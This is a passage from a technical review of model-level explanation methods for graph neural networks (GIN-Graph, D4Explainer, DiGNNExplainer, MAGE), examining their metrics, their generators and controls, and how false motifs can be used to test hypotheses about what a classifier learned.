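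The score can be low for a correct answer. A Complete-5 motif has 2 edges per node, while whole Motif graphs average about 1.36, so a perfect Complete-5 would look abnormal compared with whole graphs. Yue and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated μ and σ before or after pruning, so GNNInterpreter's low scores on Motif are hard to interpret. The pictures, which are more direct evidence, show that GIN-Graph produced all four motifs, while GNNInterpreter missed House, House-X and Complete-4.

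Both methods scored close to zero on two Cyclicity classes. A v of 0.007 means s · p · d was only about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so at least one of the three factors was tiny, but the paper does not report them separately. Red-Cyclic and Green-Cyclic differ only in colour, so the task does not explain why GIN-Graph scored 0.986 on Red-Cyclic and 0.007 on Green-Cyclic. Yue and colleagues nevertheless describe the graphs they chose for Green-Cyclic and Acyclic as acceptable, so either the score or their visual judgement must be wrong for those graphs.

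Yue and colleagues expected the explanations for MUTAG to show that NO2 and NH2 were evidence of mutagenicity, but neither method's explanations did. GIN-Graph's consisted mostly of carbon. Since the 1991 study behind MUTAG covered only nitro compounds, a generator that had learned what these molecules look like should produce nitro groups even without the classifier. If GIN-Graph's best graphs lacked them, an average score of 0.984 did not guarantee that the graphs were chemically realistic.

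### Choosing among denoised graphs

D4Explainer learns what real graphs look like by repairing damaged ones. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, use a diffusion model, which learns to reverse a gradual process of adding noise. For graphs, noise means flipping edges: with a small probability β, a pair of nodes gains an edge if it had none or loses the edge it had. After several rounds, the probability that a pair differs from its original state is

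β̄ = ½ − ½(1 − 2β₁)(1 − 2β₂)…

With β = 0.1, two rounds give β̄ = 0.18, the probability that exactly one of the two flips happens. After many rounds, β̄ approaches 0.5, where each edge is equally likely to be present or absent regardless of the original graph.

A network called the denoiser takes a damaged graph, its node features and the noise level, and predicts the probability of each edge in the original graph. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the original, multiplied by 1 − 2β̄ + 1/T, where T is the number of noise levels. As printed, this weight falls from just over 1 with no noise to 1/T with pure noise, so it emphasises the less noisy, easier cases. Chen and colleagues, however, write that it emphasises the noisier, harder ones.

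The classifier plays no part in this training. It comes in when D4Explainer generates a graph:

1. Start with a random graph of N nodes, where each edge has a probability of one half.
2. Use the denoiser to propose K clean graphs.
3. Run the classifier on all K and keep the one with the highest class probability.
4. Add slightly less noise to that graph than in the previous round, and return to step 2, for T rounds in total.

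The user must choose N in advance. The procedure generates only edges, so a molecule's atom types must come from another source. It doesn't need the classifier's gradients. *Gen-GraphEx*, another method designed to produce explanations that resemble the data, also works without access to the classifier's hidden layers.

Choosing the best of K candidates can help only if the denoiser proposes good ones. If it proposes a particular graph once in a million attempts, that graph appears among 20 candidates at most once in 50,000 rounds. For the density classifier, a denoiser trained on rings and trees would almost never propose the complete graph on five nodes. The classifier would score rings higher than trees, so D4Explainer would return a ring, which would not reveal the density rule.

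Chen and colleagues compared D4Explainer with XGNN on several classifiers. The table shows the results for the two graph classifiers. One uses Mutagenicity, which the paper calls Mutag, and the other uses BA-3Motif, a set of 3,000 synthetic graphs that each have a cycle, a grid or a house attached to a random base graph. Each figure is the class probability averaged over 100 explanation graphs.

| Dataset | Nodes | D4Explainer | XGNN |
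|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 6 | 0.832 | 0.523 |
| Mutagenicity | 7 | 0.856 | 0.824 |
| Mutagenicity | 8 | 0.920 | 0.875 |
| BA-3Motif | 5 | 0.997 | 0.632 |
| BA-3Motif | 6 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| BA-3Motif | 7 | 0.998 | 0.834 |

D4Explainer's graphs were also sparser than XGNN's. If the density formula counts each edge in both directions, as the paper's other figures suggest, the reported densities imply about 10 edges for an eight-atom molecule, compared with 14 for XGNN. Real molecules in this dataset have about one edge per atom, so D4Explainer's graphs were closer to the real density but still too dense. Chen and colleagues measured other aspects of realism only for the method's separate counterfactual mode, which makes small changes to a given graph.

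The number of rounds made a large difference. For six-atom molecules with 20 candidates per round, the average probability was 0.524 after 10 rounds, 0.812 after 50 and 0.832 after 100. With 50 rounds, increasing the candidates per round from 10 to 30 raised it only from 0.799 to 0.823. Chen and colleagues did not test the method with only one candidate per round, which would have shown what the denoiser produces without the classifier's influence.

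### Graphs with several node types and real features

In many real graphs, nodes have features as well as types. In DBLP, a bibliographic database, the nodes are authors, papers, conferences and terms, and authors have features that record the keywords of their papers. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, by Das and Heindorf, introduces DiGNNExplainer for such data. Its main example is a GNN that assigns each author to one of four research areas. This is node classification, but Das and Heindorf also tested the method on graph classifiers.

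DBLP is a single graph with 26,128 nodes, so DiGNNExplainer first samples small subgraphs from it to use as training examples. Each sample starts at a random author node and expands from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches a set number of nodes. Das and Heindorf collected 200 samples for each size from 10 to 15 nodes and trained a separate diffusion model for each size to generate the edges and node types.

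Other diffusion models generate the features. For a list of keywords, noise randomly changes entries to other valid values, never to fractions such as 0.37. Das and Heindorf trained one model for papers, one for terms, and one for the authors in each research area.

DiGNNExplainer then generated 1,536 graphs, 256 of each size. It discarded those that connected node types never connected in the real data, leaving 231 valid graphs for DBLP. The classifier scored the author nodes in these graphs. For each research area, the graph containing the highest-scoring author node became the explanation.

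DiGNNExplainer achieved an average class probability of 0.999 on DBLP, while GNNInterpreter achieved 0.561 on a simplified version of DBLP with a different classifier. Das and Heindorf used the simplified version because the older methods could not handle several kinds of nodes with real features. DiGNNExplainer scored 0.641 in the simplified test, so most of the difference between 0.999 and 0.561 came from the change of data and classifier.

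DiGNNExplainer's results for graph classifiers were mixed. It averaged 1.0 on MUTAG, ahead of XGNN at 0.952, GNNInterpreter at 0.780 and D4Explainer at 0.433. On BA-3Motif it averaged 0.432, below D4Explainer's 0.666. Das and Heindorf attribute the low scores on synthetic data to a classifier that strongly favoured one class. But D4Explainer's result suggests that DiGNNExplainer failed to generate higher-scoring graphs that existed.

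The realism of DiGNNExplainer's graphs was also mixed. Das and Heindorf compared them with real graphs using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are, with 0 meaning identical. On MUTAG, DiGNNExplainer matched the real distribution of node degrees slightly better than the other methods (0.213, against 0.216 for XGNN). It did much worse than XGNN (1.042, against 0.080) on the spectrum, a set of numbers calculated from the adjacency matrix that reflects a graph's overall shape.

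Das and Heindorf also report "ground-truth faithfulness", the share of known motifs that appear in an explanation graph. For real datasets, they found these motifs without using the classifier, by searching the data for tightly connected groups of nodes. The measure therefore shows whether an explanation resembles its class in the data, which a generator trained on the same data should achieve anyway. It does not show whether the explanation reflects what the model uses, which is the usual meaning of faithfulness.

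The choice of generator can greatly affect the explanations. For IMDB, a film database, Das and Heindorf compared diffusion models with a variational autoencoder, another type of generator, using the same 3,066 features. The autoencoder's explanations had an average class probability of 0.999 but contained only 36% of the motifs, while the diffusion models' explanations averaged 0.955 and contained 89%. The classifier's scores were high in both cases, so they don't explain the large difference in motifs.

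### Separating the data from the classifier

A generated molecule may contain a carbon ring because the ring raises the class score, or because most molecules in the training data have one. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image classifiers, arranges methods on a scale from unconstrained optimisation to searching a dataset for real examples. Trained generators are near the dataset end, where the results look more realistic but come with a "risk of misleading correlations". Yue and colleagues distinguish explaining a model from explaining a dataset and require the model's feedback to guide the generator, but this doesn't show which features of the generated graph come from that feedback and which come from the training data.

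A simple check is to generate graphs without guidance from the classifier and compare them with the guided ones. One could set λ to 0 in GIN-Graph, use one candidate per round in D4Explainer, or pick one of DiGNNExplainer's valid graphs at random. If 90% of the graphs contain a carbon ring with or without guidance, the ring is no evidence of what the classifier uses. None of the three papers reports this comparison. A graph can get all its features from the training data without copying any training graph, so a lack of copies doesn't show that explanations reflect the classifier. The evaluation of *MAGE* found no copies among its explanations and took this as a sign that they did reflect it.

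Guidance can make a feature more common even if the classifier doesn't use it. Suppose half of all real graphs have feature A, and feature B occurs in 90% of the graphs with A and 10% of those without it. Without guidance, half of the generated graphs will contain B. If a classifier that responds only to A guides the generator, all the generated graphs will have A and 90% will have B.

A stronger control is to keep the generator's training data the same and change what the classifier has learned. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports such an experiment with images. Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. They cut the altered images into quarters and rearranged them for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They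 then used the same image generator to explain all three. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. The generator had been trained on ordinary images, so the alterations must have come from the classifiers.

Other generators may respond less to changes in their weights. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) describes an experiment with a generator of human faces in which most changes to a single unit's weights made no meaningful difference to the picture, though some had a large effect.

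For graphs, one could train one classifier to detect A and another to detect B, then explain both with the same generator. If the generator learned from the correlated data above, the explanations would be hard to tell apart. The graphs generated for the A classifier would all have A, and 90% would also have B. The reverse would hold for the B classifier. If the generator instead learned from graphs in which A and B occurred independently, each in half the graphs, the feature that a classifier ignored would stay at 50%. This would show which feature each classifier uses, without changing the classifiers.

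Another option is to compare the real classifier with one trained on shuffled labels, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) does for instance-level explanations of images. The second classifier can memorise its training data but cannot learn any real connection between features and classes. If the explanation graphs for the two classifiers look the same, they cannot be evidence of what the real one learned.

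DiGNNExplainer can explain a new classifier quickly because it can reuse the same candidate graphs, provided the classifier accepts them. On MUTAG, training the generator took 6,699 seconds, but scoring the candidates and choosing the explanations took only 0.83 seconds. D4Explainer can likewise reuse its denoiser. GIN-Graph has to train a new generator for each classifier, because the old generator's weights retain the influence of the classifier that guided it. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) describes this effect in a trained instance-level method. After the explained network's weights were reset, the new explanations still had a correlation of 0.272 with the old ones.

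The comparison also needs a measure of how much the generated graphs vary between runs on the same classifier. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a graph-based weather model, provides a template. It compares the trained model's explanations with those of five randomised copies, and compares the copies with one another.

These controls are still needed even if a second classifier agrees with the explained one. *ProtoGuide* (2026) uses a classifier with a different architecture to check whether generated graphs belong to the intended class. This is a good test of the generator, but two accurate classifiers would probably also agree about a graph whose features came entirely from the data.

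Density and cycles go together in the density classifier's training data, so a generator trained on that data would produce rings both for this classifier and for one that detects cycles. Adding disconnected graphs to the generator's data, such as a triangle beside a separate five-node path, would separate the two features. A true cycle detector would score that graph highly for "cyclic", while the density classifier labels it acyclic.

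## Assembling molecules from chemical parts

A generator trained on real molecules can still produce an impossible one, because it places atoms and bonds separately and a single wrong bond can break the rules of valency. *MAGE*, which Zhaoning Yu and Hongyang Gao presented at ICLR in 2025, avoids this by building with larger pieces. It cuts real molecules into motifs such as rings and nitro groups, selects the motifs most closely tied to a class, and joins them into new molecules.

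### Why single atoms go wrong

The six carbons of a benzene ring share electrons around the whole ring, and chemists call the bonds between them aromatic. In *Junction Tree Variational Autoencoder for Molecular Graph Generation*, Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2018) point out that an aromatic bond is invalid unless the entire ring is present. A generator that adds one atom at a time therefore produces several invalid fragments before it closes the ring. In their comparison, 89.2% of the molecules from an earlier atom-by-atom generator were valid, compared with 100% from their own generator, which builds with whole rings.

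Both of those generators learned from real molecules. XGNN and GNNInterpreter did not, and they did far worse when Yu and Gao tested them on Mutagenicity. Of XGNN's graphs, 34% of those for label 0 and 25% of those for label 1 were chemically valid. For GNNInterpreter, the figures were 11% and 21%.

XGNN's rates are surprisingly low for a method that limits how many neighbours each atom can have. XGNN does not generate bond types, so Yu and Gao gave every bond the default type in RDKit, a chemistry software library. If that default were a single bond and XGNN's limits matched RDKit's, nearly every graph should have passed. The low rates may therefore be partly due to how the test turned XGNN's graphs into molecules.

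A generator that works with single atoms can still produce valid molecules. In *Learning to Extend Molecular Scaffolds with Structural Motifs*, Maziarz, Jackson-Flux and colleagues (2021) note that a step-by-step generator can reach perfect validity by ruling out any bond that would exceed an atom's valency. Their own generator, MoLeR, does this, and they leave validity out of their comparisons because near-perfect scores are uninformative. They call this kind of validity merely "syntactic", since a molecule can obey valency and still be unstable or impossible to synthesise. Motifs help more with stability and synthesis, because a fragment cut from a real molecule is at least known to occur in one.

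### Cutting molecules into motifs

The simplest way to extract motifs is to take every ring and every bonded pair of atoms. Another way is to cut molecules at certain bonds and keep the fragments. RECAP and BRICS use chemical knowledge to choose these bonds, while other schemes use a rule about the shape of the graph. A third way is to write each molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes its structure, and split the string into common pieces with WordPiece, an algorithm from language processing.

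Statistical methods instead derive the fragments from the data. *The power of motifs as inductive bias for learning molecular distributions* (2023) describes a method that starts with single atoms, combines neighbouring fragments, adds the most frequent combination to its vocabulary, and repeats. In *MotifPiece*, Yu and Gao (2023) argue for a statistical approach because fixed rules may extract motifs that are rare in the data.

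The MAGE experiments, however, used a fixed rule from *Hierarchical Generation of Molecular Graphs using Structural Motifs* (Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2020). The rule cuts a bond that isn't part of a ring if at least one of its atoms is in a ring and both atoms have at least two neighbours. In nitrobenzene without its hydrogens, it cuts the bond between the six-carbon ring and the nitrogen, which separates the ring from the nitro group. In chlorobenzene, the chlorine has only one neighbour, so the rule makes no cut and the whole molecule is a single motif.

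The method used to build the vocabulary of parts affects what an explanation can contain, even before the classifier scores anything. In *The power of motifs as inductive bias for learning molecular distributions*, rings made up 36% of the statistical vocabulary but 55% of one produced by cutting bonds next to rings. Cutting bonds outside rings can also keep a system of fused rings, a feature Debnath and colleagues linked to potency, in one piece, while a vocabulary of simple rings splits it up. MAGE can score the fused system as a single part only if the vocabulary keeps it whole.

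### Scoring motifs for each class

MAGE runs the classifier's message passing and pooling on a whole molecule G and on each of its motifs separately. This gives a graph embedding h_G for the molecule and an embedding h_m for each motif m. It then tries to rebuild the molecule from a weighted average of the motifs:

h′_G = Σ α_Gm h_m

A small attention layer calculates the weights α_Gm by comparing h_G with each h_m. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts them until the classifier's final layers give h′_G almost the same class probabilities as h_G, while the classifier stays fixed.

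The classifiers that Yu and Gao explain use mean pooling, so the natural weight for each motif would be its share of the molecule's atoms. If cutting the molecule did not change its node vectors, these weights would rebuild the embedding exactly. For nitrobenzene, they would be two-thirds for the ring and one-third for the nitro group. But training compares only the predictions, so the attention layer can learn other weights. If the ring and the nitro group each led to the same prediction on their own, many different weights could work equally well, and the method would have little basis for ranking one motif above the other.

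The score of motif m for class r combines these weights with the class probabilities:

S_mr = (1/n_m) Σ_G α_Gm P_r(G)

P_r(G) is the probability of class r for molecule G, and n_m is the number of molecules that contain the motif. Suppose molecule A consists of a ring and a nitro group, and molecule B is a ring alone.

| Molecule | Weight of nitro group | Weight of ring | Probability of "mutagenic" | Probability of "non-mutagenic" |
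|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | absent | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The nitro group occurs only in A, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for "mutagenic" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "non-mutagenic". The ring occurs in both, so its scores are averages:

- Mutagenic: (0.2 × 0.9 + 1.0 × 0.2)/2 = 0.19
- Non-mutagenic: (0.2 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.8)/2 = 0.41

MAGE keeps the motifs that score above a threshold θ. With θ = 0.10, the vocabulary for "mutagenic" contains both motifs, and the one for "non-mutagenic" contains only the ring. Raising θ to 0.20 removes the ring from the mutagenic vocabulary.

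A motif's scores for all the classes add up to its average weight, which is 0.60 for the ring. A motif with a high average weight can therefore pass the threshold for both classes without helping to tell them apart. A weight can also be high only because a molecule has no other motif, which is why the ring in B gets a weight of 1.

Because the score is an average, a motif found in one molecule can outscore one found in a thousand. At θ = 0.10, the vocabulary for the mutagenic class had 1,206 motifs, though the Mutagenicity dataset has only 4,337 molecules, so many of the motifs were probably rare. The selection was also lenient, since raising θ from 0.01 to 0.20 reduced the vocabulary only from 1,591 motifs to 1,073.

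The average class probability of the finished explanations was 0.962 with the threshold θ at 0.01, 0.985 at 0.05, 0.998 at 0.10 and 0.975 at 0.20. Yu and Gao suggest that a low threshold admits irrelevant motifs and a high threshold leaves too few motifs. Their main result for label 0 is identical to the average at θ = 0.10, which suggests that label 0 is the mutagenic class and that the comparison with other methods used the best of the four settings.

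### From a tree of motifs to a molecule

MAGE next turns each molecule that the classifier assigns to the class into a tree. Each selected motif and each bond outside those motifs becomes a node. MAGE connects nodes that overlap in the molecule and drops connections where necessary to remove cycles.

A variational autoencoder, adapted from a 2018 design by Jin and colleagues, learns to compress these trees into short lists of numbers and rebuild them. One part of its loss penalises mistakes in rebuilding a tree. A second part uses the classifier to penalise a tree if its embedding differs from that of the original molecule or if its predicted probability for the target class is low.

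Generating an explanation then takes four steps:

1. Draw a random list of numbers and decode it into a tree, deciding at each node whether to add another motif and which one.
2. Take one motif in the tree, list the ways to join it to its neighbours, and discard those that are chemically impossible.
3. Score the remaining combinations with the classifier and keep the one with the highest score for the target class.
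4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other motifs until the molecule is complete.

Suppose the tree contains a benzene ring and two nitro groups. The groups can attach to neighbouring carbons, to carbons with one other carbon between them, or to opposite carbons. Each arrangement gives a different molecule, and the classifier determines which one to use.

The formula in *MAGE* selects the highest-scoring molecule among all those that fit the tree, but the procedure in its appendix fixes one motif at a time, so an early choice can rule out the best molecule. The classifier may also have few options at each step. In a standard set of drug molecules, Jin and colleagues found about four possible ways to join a ring or bond to its neighbours.

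### Results on six datasets

Yu and Gao generated 1,000 graphs for each class in six datasets. The datasets were Mutagenicity, three sets of about 340 compounds each, tested for causing cancer in rats or mice (PTC_MR, PTC_MM and PTC_FM), 2,000 compounds from an antiviral screen (AIDS), and 40,353 compounds tested against lung cancer cells (NCI-H23). All of MAGE's molecules were valid. The table shows the results for four of the datasets.

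| Dataset and label | Valid, XGNN | Valid, GNNInterpreter | Class probability, XGNN | Class probability, GNNInterpreter | Class probability, MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, 0 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.899 | 0.854 | 0.998 |
| Mutagenicity, 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| PTC_FM, 0 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| PTC_FM, 1 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.989 |
| AIDS, 0 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.926 | 0.460 | 0.988 |
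| AIDS, 1 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| NCI-H23, 0 | out of memory | 0.59 | out of memory | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| NCI-H23, 1 | out of memory | 0.62 | out of memory | 1.000 | 0.993 |

MAGE's validity is perfect because step 2 discards impossible combinations, so the score is evidence that the code works, not a finding about the classifiers. The other methods' low validity is also less damaging than it looks, because a user can discard the invalid graphs. For label 1 of Mutagenicity, about 250 of XGNN's 1,000 molecules would remain.

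MAGE had the highest class probability in 10 of the 12 classes, often by a small margin. The largest gap was for label 0 of AIDS, where GNNInterpreter averaged 0.460 with a standard deviation of 0.498, which is consistent with nearly half its graphs scoring close to 1 and the rest close to 0. For label 1 of Mutagenicity, four-fifths of GNNInterpreter's graphs were impossible molecules, yet its average was almost the same as MAGE's. The classifier had evidently not learned to give such molecules low scores.

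To test the attention stage, Yu and Gao replaced it with a simpler rule that runs the classifier on each motif alone and keeps those with a class probability above 0.9. On Mutagenicity, this gave average probabilities of 0.990 and 0.989 for the two classes, compared with 0.998 and 0.994 for the full method. They write that the full method did better in every class, but in their results the simpler rule scored higher on label 1 of AIDS, at 0.994 against 0.990. Attention seems to add little to the class probability, and the experiment did not measure whether attention selects motifs that matter more to the classifier.

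MAGE's molecules still averaged 0.983 and 0.989 on Mutagenicity when the generator was trained without the part of the loss that uses the classifier. The classifier continued to choose the training molecules and rank the joins, but the generator only imitated the data. As with other trained generators, a ring in one of MAGE's molecules may therefore be there because it is common in the class, not because the classifier uses it.

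The example molecules show a clearer difference between the methods. For Mutagenicity, XGNN's graphs tend to have malformed rings and GNNInterpreter's often fall into separate pieces, while MAGE produces molecules with complete rings. Yu and Gao blame the separate pieces on GNNInterpreter's similarity term, but that term made almost no difference when Vasilcoiu and colleagues tested it. A likelier cause seems to be that GNNInterpreter draws each edge independently and only weakly penalizes disconnected graphs. Yu and Gao mainly discuss whether the examples look like molecules and do not identify motifs that distinguish mutagens from non-mutagens, so their discussion reveals little about the classifier.

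MAGE took 539 seconds to train on Mutagenicity and then 0.003 seconds to generate each molecule, compared with 29 seconds per graph for GNNInterpreter and 54 for XGNN. At those rates, MAGE takes less total time than GNNInterpreter for about 19 graphs or more. But GNNInterpreter can draw many graphs from a single search, so the comparison overstates the time it takes for anyone who does not need a new search for each graph.

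### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

The threshold can prevent MAGE from showing even a common structure. In the worked example, θ = 0.20 removes the ring from the mutagenic vocabulary. Nitrobenzene then becomes a tree with one nitro group and seven single bonds, six of them from the ring. A tree cannot contain a cycle, and MAGE joins only neighbouring nodes, so it can generate the ring only as an open chain, if at all. A user might conclude that the classifier ignores rings when the threshold caused their absence.

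A larger vocabulary would fix this case, but some patterns can't be built from any vocabulary of real fragments. For example, Gaines and colleagues' solver returned a complete graph of eight carbons for "mutagenic". No real molecule contains such a fragment, and MAGE's chemical check would reject it. For the same classifier, MAGE would return a plausible molecule, which would not show that dense clusters of carbon also raise the classifier's "mutagenic" score.

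A classifier can also rely on the absence of motifs. In *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of four shapes was attached to a random graph, and it reached 93% accuracy. For one class, random graphs without the shape scored higher than the shape did. A different kind of random graph also scored high for that class, and Saha and Bandyopadhyay concluded that the network chose the class whenever it found no convincing evidence for the other three shapes. A vocabulary of motifs cannot express this rule, even if more motifs are added. An explanation graph made of the correct shape would be readable, but it would mislead readers about how the network recognises the class.

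These limits matter less if the classifier will only receive real molecules. A chemist choosing between candidate drugs has little use for an impossible cluster of carbon, and a readable molecule is easier to check against known chemistry. The limits matter more to someone looking for flaws in the classifier, because MAGE excludes many of the inputs that would expose those flaws.

MoLeR offers a compromise because it can add either a whole motif or a single atom at each step. Maziarz and colleagues note that it can build an unusual ring that never appears in the training data. A version of MAGE with this option could use parts outside its vocabulary and still obey valency. To test whether the classifier also responds to impossible structures, one could run an unrestricted search on the same network and compare the logit margins of the best graphs of equal size from the two methods. A much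 larger margin for the unrestricted graph would show that the classifier responds strongly to something MAGE did not find or could not build.

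## Turning the picture into a hypothesis and testing it

An explanation graph does not show which of its features matter to the classifier. For example, the density classifier's best four-node graph is the complete graph, with a logit of 21. It contains triangles and longer cycles, and it has many edges for its size. Any of these features might account for the score.

A cube-shaped graph has eight nodes, each with three neighbours, and no triangles. Its logit is also 21, so triangles are not necessary. A graph made of a triangle and a separate five-node path contains a cycle but has a logit of −4, so a cycle is not enough. The remaining candidate explanation is the number of edges per node.

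Wang and Shen test their explanation graphs in a similar way:

1. Compare the explanation graph with the pattern that defines the class.
2. Write down what the two have in common, as a rule that anyone can check on a new graph.
3. Build graphs that satisfy the rule but belong to another class.
4. Run the classifier on them and count how many it puts in the target class.

The third step matters most, because several rules can fit the training data equally well. *Graph Classification with GNNs* (2024) gives a small example. Graphs in one class contain an orange, a blue and a green node joined together, while graphs in the other contain only fragments of that pattern. A network could separate the classes equally well by checking that all three colours are present or by checking that the three nodes are connected. The two rules differ only on graphs that have all three colours but not the connections,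 and the training data contain none.

### Eight false House-X motifs

The five nodes of the House-X motif all have different colours. Wang and Shen compared the motif with GNNInterpreter's imperfect explanation graph and inferred a rule from what the two had in common. The orange and red nodes each have three neighbours, none of them purple, and the green and blue nodes each have four neighbours "in a different color".

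House-X is the only graph with exactly one node of each colour that satisfies this rule, so a false motif has to use some colour more than once. Wang and Shen found eight false motifs that satisfy the rule. For each of 5,000 base graphs, they made nine versions, attaching either the true motif or one of the false ones to the same node, so that only the motif changed.

| Motif | Labelled House-X | Labelled Others | Average House-X probability |
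|---|---|---|---|
| False 1 | 3,566 | 1,434 | 0.71 |
| False 2 | 2,749 | 2,251 | 0.56 |
| False 3 | 3,192 | 1,808 | 0.64 |
| False 4 | 3,030 | 1,970 | 0.61 |
| False 5 | 2,817 | 2,183 | 0.57 |
| False 6 | 4,403 | 597 | 0.87 |
| False 7 | 3,318 | 1,682 | 0.66 |
| False 8 | 3,304 | 1,696 | 0.66 |
| True House-X | 4,990 | 10 | 1.00 |

The classifier had a test accuracy of 99.64%, but it labeled 66% of the graphs with false motifs as House-X, when the correct label for all of them is Others. Vasilcoiu and colleagues later failed to repeat the result, but the way the dataset was made could plausibly explain it.

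In the training data, every graph in the Others class has one of the four motifs with a single edge missing. Removing any edge from House-X takes a neighbour away from at least one of the four nodes in the rule. A network that only counted neighbours by colour would therefore reject every damaged House-X in the training data. The test graphs came from the same procedure, so they could not expose the shortcut either. The false motifs are errors under the dataset's definition of House-X, but the network had no examples to learn that part of the definition from.

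The rule does not fully explain the predictions. With the second false motif, the network predicted House-X for 2,749 base graphs and Others for the remaining 2,251, so the base graph also mattered. Size may be the reason, since the base graphs vary widely in size and mean pooling gives a motif less influence in a large graph, but Wang and Shen do not break the results down by size. The true motif succeeded on all but ten base graphs, so the network must also respond to something that distinguishes the true motif from the false ones.

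The experiment mainly tests whether satisfying the rule is enough for a House-X prediction, and is weaker evidence on whether each part of the rule is necessary. The classifier's high accuracy on motifs with a missing edge suggests that the numbers of neighbours matter, but the colours might not. One could test this by swapping the orange and green colours in the true motif and leaving all the edges in place. If the classifier still predicted House-X, the rule would be more specific than what the network requires.

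### A Complete-4 motif that did not fool the classifier

For Complete-4, Wang and Shen proposed that every node should have three neighbours "in a different color". Complete-4 is the only four-node graph in which every node has three neighbours. No five-node graph meets this condition, because the neighbour counts would add up to 15, and the total must be even since each edge adds two to it. The false motifs therefore need at least six nodes.

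Six of the seven false motifs each produced about 3,000 Complete-4 predictions out of 5,000, compared with all 5,000 for the true motif. None of these motifs produced more than four House-X predictions, so an unfamiliar motif is not enough by itself to trigger that class.

The coloured cube shows why a message-passing network might confuse such motifs. Suppose the cube has four colours and opposite corners share a colour. Each node then has one neighbour of each of the other three colours, as in a Complete-4 with four colours. After one layer of message passing, nodes of the same colour have the same vector in both graphs, so they also receive the same messages in every later layer. With mean pooling, the two graphs end up with identical embeddings.

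This kind of network cannot distinguish a separate cube from a separate Complete-4, however it is trained. Attaching them to a base graph creates a difference between them, because the connecting edge touches only one corner and the cube contributes eight nodes to the average, while Complete-4 contributes four. This may be why the false motifs in the experiment succeeded less often than the true one.

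The seventh false motif satisfies the stated rule but produced only 2 Complete-4 predictions. Wang and Shen nevertheless conclude that their analysis was correct. The six successes support that conclusion, but the seventh shows that the rule is incomplete.

The wording may be part of the problem. "Three neighbours in a different colour" could mean that each neighbour's colour differs from the node's own, or that the three neighbours also differ from one another. A graph that joins each of three red nodes to each of three blue nodes satisfies the first reading but not the second, and a message-passing network can easily tell it from Complete-4. If the seventh motif is of this kind, the second reading would be a better rule. The revised rule could then be tested on new motifs, since the old ones were used to form it.

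Wang and Shen also suggest that, in Shape, the network recognises a Wheel by several triangles that share a node, and a Grid by several polygons that share edges. They do not test these rules. A windmill graph would test the first one, because its triangles all meet at the hub but no rim connects one triangle to the next.

### Nitro groups in random graphs and in real molecules

MUTAG has no exact motif to imitate, so Wang and Shen varied the amount of the suspected pattern, the NO2 group. Their explanation graph for the mutagenic class contained five of these groups. In the experiment described earlier, they replaced five random three-atom groups with NO2 groups, one at a time, on 1,000 random graphs.

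| NO2 groups | Average probability of "mutagenic" | Labelled mutagenic, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 83 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 242 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 604 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 929 |

Since the rest of each graph stayed the same, the replacements caused the increase. But each replacement also removed three random atoms, and some of those atoms may have lowered the mutagenic score. Replacing the random groups with groups of three carbons would show how much of the increase came from removing the original atoms.

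The result is harder to apply to real molecules. The average MUTAG molecule has about 18 atoms, and five nitro groups would use 15 of them, leaving too few for even one benzene ring. The classifier labelled only 8% of the random graphs with two nitro groups as mutagenic, yet it identifies real mutagens well, with an F1 score of 0.961. So something besides the number of nitro groups must contribute to the prediction for an ordinary mutagen. The carbon rings are an obvious candidate, since random graphs rarely contain structures like fused benzene rings.

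Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *DT+GNN*, found a very different rule for the same dataset. They built a graph network that sorts nodes into a few discrete states, then replaced each of its learned functions with a small decision tree, so that one can read the rule directly from the trees. They also confirmed that every molecule in MUTAG has an NO2 group.

Their network counts the atoms that have three neighbours, each with at least two neighbours of its own. If there are four or more such atoms, it predicts "mutagenic". This simple rule is 89% accurate.

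In nitrobenzene, only the carbon attached to the nitro group counts. The nitrogen also has three neighbours, but it doesn't count because its two oxygens have no other neighbours. The total is 1, so the rule correctly labels nitrobenzene non-mutagenic. When two rings fuse, the two carbons they share also count. A chain of three fused rings has four shared carbons, and the carbon attached to a nitro group makes five, so the rule labels the molecule mutagenic. This fits Debnath and colleagues' finding that compounds with three or more fused rings are much more potent.

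Each nitro group on a ring adds one to the count, so a network using this rule could also become more likely to predict "mutagenic" as nitro groups are added, even if it could not recognise nitrogen or oxygen. Wang and Shen's classifier may not use this rule, but their experiment does not exclude it or a similar one. A better test would start with real mutagens and change the atoms of each nitro group to carbon, keeping the bonds. If the classifier still predicted "mutagenic", the shape of the group would matter more than its atoms. These molecules would also be artificial, but they would keep the rings that the random graphs lack.

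### When a class has no pattern of its own

GNNInterpreter's explanation graph for "non-mutagenic" contained no oxygen and no recognisable motif. The network still gave the graph a probability of 1 for that class, so the graph may accurately reflect a network that treats "non-mutagenic" as its default.

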